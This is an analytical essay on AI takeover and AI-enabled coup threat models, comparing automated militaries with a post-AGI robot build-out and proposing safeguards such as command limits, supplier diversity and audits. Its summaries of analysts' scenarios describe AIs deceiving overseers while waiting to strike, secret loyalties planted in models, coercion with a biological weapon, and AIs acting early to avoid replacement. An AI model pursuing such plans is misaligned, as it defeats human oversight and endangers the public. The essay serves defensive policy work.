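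Forethought's April 2025 study of coups mostly describes the mixed case, in which AGI comes first and armies automate quickly with its help. In one scenario, the US government puts its most advanced AI work into a single project in 2030. The project's head replaces his researchers with AI systems and has them build secret loyalty to him into every later generation. The military then deploys drones and tanks that secretly serve him, and he eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House. The study treats AI that surpasses human experts within 5 or 10 years as plausible but not certain.

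Shulman described a similar sequence in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagines that misaligned AI systems have secretly taken over the computers that people use to supervise them. If the AIs do nothing suspicious, people keep building chip factories, robots and weapons with their help. Eventually a government gives its largely automated military an order, and the military ignores it. Industry would be growing so fast by then that people might have built this force in months.

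In Shulman's account, when a robot army gets built depends on rivalry as well as technology. He thinks a country with a lead of a year or two could put off building an army that might overthrow it, but would be much more tempted to take the risk once its rivals had nearly caught up. He adds that AI systems already running all the robots and factories could use them even if nobody had built a formal army, so his scenario covers both the mixed case and the post-AGI route.

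A July 2024 interview by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has a heading on government and politics after AGI, which covers the difficulty of preventing coups once AI is key to the military and police. This fits Shulman's earlier account but adds little evidence for it, because the heading may only reflect how Wiblin organised the conversation.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a "sudden robot coup" to 80,000 Hours in July 2025, in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and the armies then take over. He said this would not require very superhuman AI. He still places it late among takeover scenarios, after AI has automated AI research. Earlier attempts would rely on things like escaping from a company's control or hacking on a massive scale. He put the chance of automating AI research at 25%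 within four years and 50% within eight, or by mid-2033.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, describes the post-AGI route most clearly. In the interview that Rodriguez summarised, he describes superintelligence arriving first and people then converting car factories to make robots, much as governments redirected civilian factories in past wars. He says that whoever builds this robot economy first gains an enormous military advantage, and he expects AI takeover by default from there. This is a stronger claim than Greenblatt's, because "by default" means that Kokotajlo thinks takeover is likely unless somebody prevents it.

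Karnofsky's 2022 post covers both routes. He thinks AIs may well come to operate military drones, but that a takeover would not require this. An AI could instead set up a "headquarters", a property where it could run servers and build its own weapons without being shut down. If it already operated many drones, it could use them to defend the headquarters while it built more. An automated army could therefore make a build-out easier to start, and one takeover could use both routes.

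Cotra's sequence of milestones, published on Planned Obsolescence, also puts AGI before fully automated militaries. But an army could be dangerous well before it was fully automated, so her sequence doesn't rule out an earlier seizure of power.

### Analysts who start with today's armies

In their August 2026 LessWrong post, Khursheed and Turner put more weight on the weapons that governments already buy. They argue that ordinary procurement lowers the capability an AI needs for a takeover, but this is not a prediction of when a takeover could happen. An AI capable of taking control of those weapons might not exist until AGI does, so their argument fits the mixed case as well as the pre-AGI route.

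ARI warned in its April 2026 report that human oversight becomes harder to ensure as militaries commit to more autonomous weapons. This also suggests that decisions made before AGI matter. But the warning is about war, not takeover, so it doesn't show that anyone would exploit those decisions before AGI.

Scharre expects armies to automate slowly. In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he called a shift to swarms over the next several decades "probably eventually likely". The shift could come sooner if a major war shows that swarms work. His estimate alone doesn't show which route would come first, since AGI could arrive before or after the shift.

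A coup would also require less than Scharre's swarms. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast in August 2025 that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only about 10% of an army's AI systems, as long as the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Partly automated armies could therefore be dangerous long before thousands of drones fight each other at machine speed.

Lee's views imply that armies would probably automate before robots were mass-produced, although he was discussing the economy. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, he said AI could direct a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could cost-effectively do everything people can. If he is right, armies could have many years to automate between AGI and the arrival of a robot workforce.

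| Analyst | Date | What comes first? | Stated or inferred? | How strong is the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Wars Journal essay | August 2026 | AGI, then AI-controlled operations | Stated | Confident prediction, about war |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | April 2025 | AGI, then military automation in most of their paths | Mostly stated | Plausible scenarios |
| Shulman | June 2023 | Advanced AI, then robot industry and armies | Stated | One of several scenarios |
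| Greenblatt | July 2025 | Automated AI research, then robot armies | Inferred from his early and late scenarios | Plausible scenario |
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | Superintelligence, then robot factories | Stated | Expected by default |
| Karnofsky | 2022 | Human-level AI, then either kind of force | Inferred | Military use likely over time, but unnecessary |
| Cotra | 2026 | AI-run production, then wholly automated militaries | Stated | Part of a sequence of milestones |
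| Khursheed and Turner | August 2026 | Armed machines, with AGI's date left open | Inferred | Argument about capability, not a dated forecast |
| Scharre | October 2025 | No order; armies take several decades | Not applicable | Tentative forecast |
| Lee | 2026 | Automated armies before a robot workforce | Inferred | Confident only that robots will be slow |

The analysts who expect AGI to come first mostly study the risks of advanced AI, and they tend to expect AGI soon. Scharre studies armies and Lee has reported on robots, and both expect physical change to be slow. Some of the disagreement about which route comes first is therefore about how soon AGI will arrive and how quickly it will affect the physical world.

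### How the order depends on AGI's date

Suppose armies become dangerously automated in year *M*, AGI arrives in year *A*, and AI-directed industry takes another *L* years to build enough robots to amount to military force.

- If *M* is earlier than *A*, the pre-AGI route comes first.
- If *M* falls between *A* and *A* + *L*, the mixed case comes first.
- If *A* + *L* is earlier than *M*, the post-AGI route comes first.

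If robots can already do most physical work when AGI arrives, two to five years is a reasonable range for *L*. Two years would allow for roughly a million robots, and five years for perhaps ten million or more. Neither number is a known threshold for taking over a country.

Forecasts of *A* differ by more than twenty years, partly because they define AGI differently. On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. An AI can meet that definition by passing a few tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. Most arguments about an industrial explosion use "AGI" to mean AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, so 2028 is probably too early for AGI in that sense.

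*AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't delay it, so AGI would have to arrive by then too. The 2030 date is a premise of the scenario, not the group's median forecast.

The Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032. This definition is more demanding and includes a test in which a robot assembles a model car from instructions. An AI that met it would already have some of the physical skill needed for a build-out, so *L* could be shorter than after an AGI that could only do office work. However, a robot that can assemble a model car may still be far from able to repair a power station.

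The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. To count as AGI, an AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could do most cognitive work at a competitive cost years before it met this standard. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

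No comparable forecast gives a specific year for *M*, so the table uses three illustrative years. The latest is 2045, which is about the earliest year that Scharre's "several decades" could plausibly mean.

| AGI arrives in | Build-out yields force in | If armies become dangerous in 2031 | If in 2035 | If in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030–2033 | Post-AGI route if *L* is under three years; mixed case if longer | Post-AGI route | Post-AGI route |
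| 2032 | 2034–2037 | Pre-AGI route | Post-AGI route if *L* is under three years; mixed case if longer | Post-AGI route |
| 2050 | 2052–2055 | Pre-AGI route | Pre-AGI route | Pre-AGI route |

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can consider military automation the nearer danger without expecting armies to automate quickly, but someone who expects AGI in 2028 would have to expect them to do so extraordinarily fast. The US military's experience with Replicator and its successors, especially the slow progress on swarm software, makes such rapid automation unlikely.

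The two-to-five-year range for *L* could easily be too short. If AGI arrived in 2028 but robots took another five years to become good enough for most physical work, the build-out would produce a dangerous force in 2035–2038 instead of 2030–2033. An army that became dangerous in 2034 would then come first, through the mixed case. If the delay lasted decades, as Lee thinks it could, the build-out would almost never come first.

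### AGI would also speed up the armies

The table assumes that AGI would not affect the date of military automation, which is unrealistic, because armies would use AGI to speed up their own research. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 and armies would not have become dangerously automated without it until 2045. The table puts the build-out first in that case. But if AGI helped armies reach that point in two years, they would be dangerously automated in 2034, before any build-out that took longer than two years was complete.

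If AGI arrives in the next decade or so, which route comes first depends mainly on whether armies or factories can put it to use faster. Armies have an advantage because they already own weapons. Shulman expects AI to strengthen existing forces relatively quickly by interpreting sensor data and guiding missiles and vehicles, and newly built equipment to add to this later. To illustrate the effect of better targeting, he recalled casualty ratios of about 100 to 1 in the early fighting of the two Iraq wars.

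But even with better targeting, an army is still hard to seize while people fly its aircraft and give its orders. Software would have to replace those people, and commanders might want years of testing before allowing that. A country with a comfortable lead might also wait, as Shulman suggests. A company that builds robots for its own factories needs permission from fewer people, at least until a government intervenes.

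If AGI arrives by the mid-2030s, the mixed case still seems most likely to come first. Armies could start with drones that factories already make by the million, whereas the build-out would require expanding whole industries. If AGI arrives nearer 2050, the pre-AGI route is the better guess. Neither judgement deserves much confidence, because nobody has seen an army adopt AGI, and a war could shorten testing from years to months.

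### Possible, used or more likely?

Analysts discussing which danger comes first often merge three questions that can have different answers: which route will become possible first, which one somebody will use first, and which one is more likely to lead to a seizure of power, regardless of when.

The timing comparison is about when each route becomes possible, and that depends on who wants power. Narrow, obedient machines might be enough for a coup but not for an AI takeover, so a general or a president could have the opportunity to seize power with an automated army years before an AI could do so with the same army.

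An AI might also pass up its first opportunity. In Shulman's main scenario, AIs have reason to wait because people keep building the infrastructure that the AIs will later control. But he says some might act early because their developers could replace them with a later generation that has different goals, or because somebody could discover their plans. An AI that acted early would favour methods that require a lot of knowledge but little equipment, such as cyber attacks, stolen money and biological weapons.

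The first attempt at takeover might therefore use neither an automated army nor a robot industry. Shulman describes an AI that threatens governments with a biological weapon to stop them from destroying its servers while it builds robots that can survive without people. Patel objected that a government would surely realize it was only helping the AI defeat it later. Shulman replied that leaders might still prefer an uncertain bargain to certain death. In this scenario, robots help the AI keep power and become independent, but it doesn't rely on them to win the first confrontation.

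People could also use AI to seize power without automated weapons. Davidson told Filan that executive coups, by leaders already in office, are rare but "not off the cards at all" even without AI. He cited Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could give such a leader better political advice than the opposition has and replace officials who refuse to cooperate. Davidson treats robots that fully replace soldiers as the extreme case, so the first AI-enabled coup could happen while soldiers are still human, if enough of them stand aside.

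The route that comes first may still be the less likely one to produce a takeover or coup, because an early opportunity may rarely lead to one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of armies becoming dangerously automated before AGI and, if they do, a 5% chance that somebody seizes power through them before AGI. The pre-AGI route would then have a 1.5% chance of producing a takeover or coup. If there were a 60% chance of a large robot build-out after AGI, and a 10% chance that such a build-out led to a seizure of power, the post-AGI route would have a 6% chance, four times as high.

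Khursheed and Turner could therefore be right that today's procurement creates an unusually early opportunity, and Kokotajlo could also be right that most of the danger comes after superintelligence. Of these analysts, Kokotajlo comes closest to estimating the overall likelihood, because he calls takeover after a robot build-out the default. Most of the others describe what could happen without saying how likely it is. The build-out has also had little scrutiny, even among people who study advanced AI. According to a Forethought podcast page, the industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion, the rapid improvement of AI by AI.

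## How should the likely order shape safety priorities?

The likely order should influence which safety measures people adopt first, but each measure's deadline matters more. For example, it is easier to limit who may command a drone fleet before an army buys the fleet, so that measure has an early deadline even if a later robot build-out turns out to be the greater danger.

Forethought made most of the detailed proposals and wants them in place by the time AI can meaningfully help someone stage a coup. Khursheed and Turner's arguments about procurement and secrecy give separate reasons to change how armies buy weapons and report failures.

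### Measures for automated armies

Forethought recommends that militaries buy autonomous weapons from several manufacturers, so that no single company could stage a coup by subverting its own products. This would not help if every manufacturer designed its weapons with the same company's AI, so the AI should also come from several developers. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggested that one developer's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. The arrangement works only while at least two developers have AI of similar quality, and the army would have to pay for both systems and get them to work together.

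Command could be limited in two ways. An army could keep its present hierarchy, with each junior officer controlling a few machines, so that a general could use a large force only through those officers. The officers could still refuse illegal orders, but the army would give up much of the advantage of a swarm. Alternatively, thousands of machines could act together, but only on orders approved by several people. Larger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful changes.

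Forethought also wants military AI to refuse illegal orders. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human insurrection. Machines could apply this rule without settling constitutional questions, although they would have to tell citizens from foreign invaders.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that people can follow the law too much, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that today's rules should not become impossible to change. Machines that refused illegal orders would protect a parliament from a general who wanted to close it, but they might also enforce an unjust regime's laws more reliably than people would.

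Forethought proposes a remote off-switch as a last resort. It would work through fixed code, so it wouldn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. A coup plotter could use the switch to disable units that might have defended the government. Giving different officers separate switches would reduce that risk.

ARI proposes that autonomous weapons pass certification before the military awards a contract. Manufacturers would have to disclose design choices early enough for officials to demand changes, and Congress would see the same evidence as the military about when a system is likely to fail. The Pentagon already has a directive that requires tests and senior reviews, but the Pentagon's own officials conduct the reviews.

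At present, Congress may have to ask whether AI played a part in a disaster. The Record reported that lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to say whether it had used AI in a deadly strike on an Iranian school in the opening hours of the 2026 war. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the defence bill the House passed on 22 July would set up a programme to track and fix AI faults across the department. One unit could then learn from another's mistakes, but legislators would benefit only if they saw the results. The committee version of the bill also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version by late July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense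 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called on Congress to add safeguards.

### Measures for a robot build-out

Forethought would want close oversight of any automated factory that could switch quickly and discreetly from making ordinary robots to making weapons, whatever its owner intends to make. Read literally, this rule would cover a great many factories, including car plants, so regulators would need a threshold, perhaps based on how fast a factory could switch and how many machines it could make. Oversight would be easiest early on, when there were few factories to inspect.

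General-purpose robots already in use should have safeguards similar to those for weapons if someone could quickly turn them into a military force. For a large fleet, that might mean requiring several people to approve a software update, or letting the manufacturer update only a small share of the robots at a time. The main drawback is that urgent security fixes would also arrive later.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty. On 21 November 2026, the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to develop an international instrument within two years, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. Nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and any member can block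 a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. A ban on targeting people would remove some of the machines most useful for suppressing a revolt. It would not limit robot factories, and neither does the new dialogue between the United States and China.

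*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons to make agreements before a build-out begins. Norms that states set now for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Rivals can also more easily agree to share power before they know who will win. A government should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them, but a government that has already won has little reason to share.

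### Measures that help on both routes

Alignment research tries to prevent misaligned AI. Fujimoto and Benz think current safety methods cannot guarantee that advanced models will behave reliably in military use. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

An alignment audit, which searches a model for hidden objectives, could uncover a loyalty that an executive had planted or an aim that arose by accident. Forethought wants outside auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its edit history, because some ways of planting a loyalty would be much easier to detect there. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places and regularly check the model against it for changes.

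Security would have to protect against a company's most senior staff, since they are the most likely to plant a loyalty in a model and may be able to demand access. Forethought suggests dividing a model's training among separate teams and having several people review all the code. It acknowledges that this could slow research.

Forethought also hoped that AI companies would restrict misuse through their contracts with governments, because a government cannot change a contract's terms alone. American policy has since moved in the opposite direction, most clearly in the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which limits companies' control over AI the military depends on. Legislators may therefore have to write into law the limits that Forethought wanted companies to negotiate.

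Davidson thinks most of these measures reduce the risks of both coups and misalignment. The main conflict is over whether to combine AI development in a single national project. That could reduce racing and make theft harder, but the army would then depend on one developer, and outsiders might not know enough to audit it.

A leader who wanted power could try to repeal many of these rules. Forethought still expects the rules to help, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Rules that impose little burden would also be harder to repeal on grounds of efficiency.

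The table gives a more specific deadline for each measure than Forethought's general one, based on when the measure would stop working or become much harder to adopt.

| Measure | Route | Who could adopt it? | Needed before | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Armies | Militaries | One company's AI designs most weapons | Duplication | The Pentagon has several AI suppliers, but no known rule against relying on one |
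| Limits on one person's command | Armies | Legislatures, militaries | Armies field large autonomous units | Slower orders | No known rule for autonomous forces |
| Weapons that refuse illegal orders | Armies | Developers, militaries | Weapons can act on broad orders | Wrong refusals in unclear cases | US policy stresses the chain of command |
| Independent testing | Armies | Legislatures, militaries | Contract award | Delay, and more people with access to secrets | Pentagon reviews are internal |
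| Reporting of failures | Armies | Legislatures, militaries | Faulty systems spread to many units | Enemies might learn of weaknesses | In the House bill, not yet law when the House passed it |
| Oversight of robot factories | Build-out | Governments | Factories can switch quickly to weapons | Inspections, and risk to trade secrets | No known scheme aimed at this risk |
| Limits on control of robot fleets | Build-out | Regulators, manufacturers | Fleets are large enough to be dangerous | Slower updates | No known rule |
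| Agreements between states | Build-out, and armies if they cover weapons | Governments | One side has a clear lead | A rival might cheat | Two-year mandate on weapons; nothing binding |
| Alignment research | Both | AI developers, governments | AI is capable of takeover | Skilled researchers and computing power | Under way, without a reliable solution |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Both | AI developers, outside auditors | AI builds its successors or designs weapons | Wide access to code and data | Research under way; no known requirement for military AI |
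| Security against insiders | Both | AI developers, militaries | AI builds its successors or designs weapons | Slower research | No company publicly known to have secured its models against its own leaders |

### How a closing window changes the choice

Suppose a government has enough staff to work on one measure at a time. Measure X limits how much military force one person can direct. It would reduce the chance of a takeover or coup by 20 percentage points if automated armies come first, and by nothing otherwise. Measure Y, oversight of robot factories, would reduce it by 40 points if the build-out comes first, and by nothing otherwise. These numbers are invented for illustration. If *p* is the probability that armies come first, X removes 20*p* points on average and Y removes 40(1 − *p*). X is the better choice only if

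20*p* > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

Here *p* should include the mixed case, because X would also apply to armies that automate after AGI. So someone who doubts that armies will automate before AGI could still put *p* quite high.

If *p* is 40%, X removes 8 points and Y removes 24. But suppose X has to be in place within two years, before the army signs its main contracts, while Y can wait. A government that starts with X can adopt both and remove 32 points. If it starts with Y, it removes only 24, because it will be too late for X by the time Y is finished.

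This result depends on how likely Y is to remain available if it is delayed. Suppose that delaying X creates a 60% chance that it can no longer be adopted, and that the chance for Y is 10%. Starting with X then removes 8 + 0.9 × 24 = 29.6 points, and starting with Y removes 24 + 0.4 × 8 = 27.2. If the chance of losing Y rises to 30%, starting with X removes only 24.8 points, so Y should come first. With *p* at 40%, X should come first only if delay is more than three times as likely to rule out X as to rule out Y. If the government could only ever adopt one of them, the risk of losing X through delay would not be a reason to choose it.

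Some evidence suggests that time to set military rules is running out. The Cipher Brief reports that Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons at a pace its directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive needed updating. But Congress had not funded the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request by late November, so it probably still has time to attach conditions to the largest purchases.

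Factory oversight can probably wait longer, because robots capable of most physical work don't exist yet. Delaying agreements between states is riskier, because treaties take years to negotiate and both sides have the most reason to sign before either is clearly ahead.

### The case against ranking by order

Ranking measures by route could distract from misaligned AI, which might use either an army or a robot industry. In the example, an alignment measure that removed 25 points on either route would be better than X whichever route came first, and better than Y whenever *p* was above 37.5%. Choosing it would therefore require only a rough estimate of *p*.

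Alignment would not prevent a coup, though, because a plotter wants an army that reliably obeys. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of AI takeover at roughly the same, but he called his number "very made up". If he is about right, completely solving alignment would still leave a large part of the danger.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that somebody might use less advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company before superintelligence is developed. The superintelligence would then work for them, which weakens the argument some people would make that an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems.

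Limits on military AI might also help a rival that didn't adopt them. The essay in Small Wars Journal predicts that any military that insists on human supervision will lose. Michael gave the example of an interceptor in space that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, which would leave no time for several officials to approve the shot.

Most of the proposed measures wouldn't require that. Approval could be required for changes of objective instead of individual shots, and missile interceptors could be exempt because they can't be used to police a city. Protection against hackers and a choice of suppliers would make an army harder for a foreign enemy to disable. Independent testing is more likely to cause a real delay, and a country under attack might reasonably shorten the testing.

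Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, but they point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without limiting their forces. These measures would put neither side at much of a disadvantage, though they would do little to prevent a coup.

Work on weapons could also take people and money away from making AI development safe. Fujimoto and Benz have the opposite worry, that a focus on superintelligence leads people to neglect immediate military risks. Much of the weapons work needs different people, since a procurement lawyer who drafts command rules probably would not otherwise do alignment research. But Fujimoto and Benz also want AI researchers, whose time is limited, to take a leading role in arms control. These researchers could contribute most by working out how to check what an AI system will do, which matters on both routes, while lawyers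 and inspectors deal with contracts and factories.
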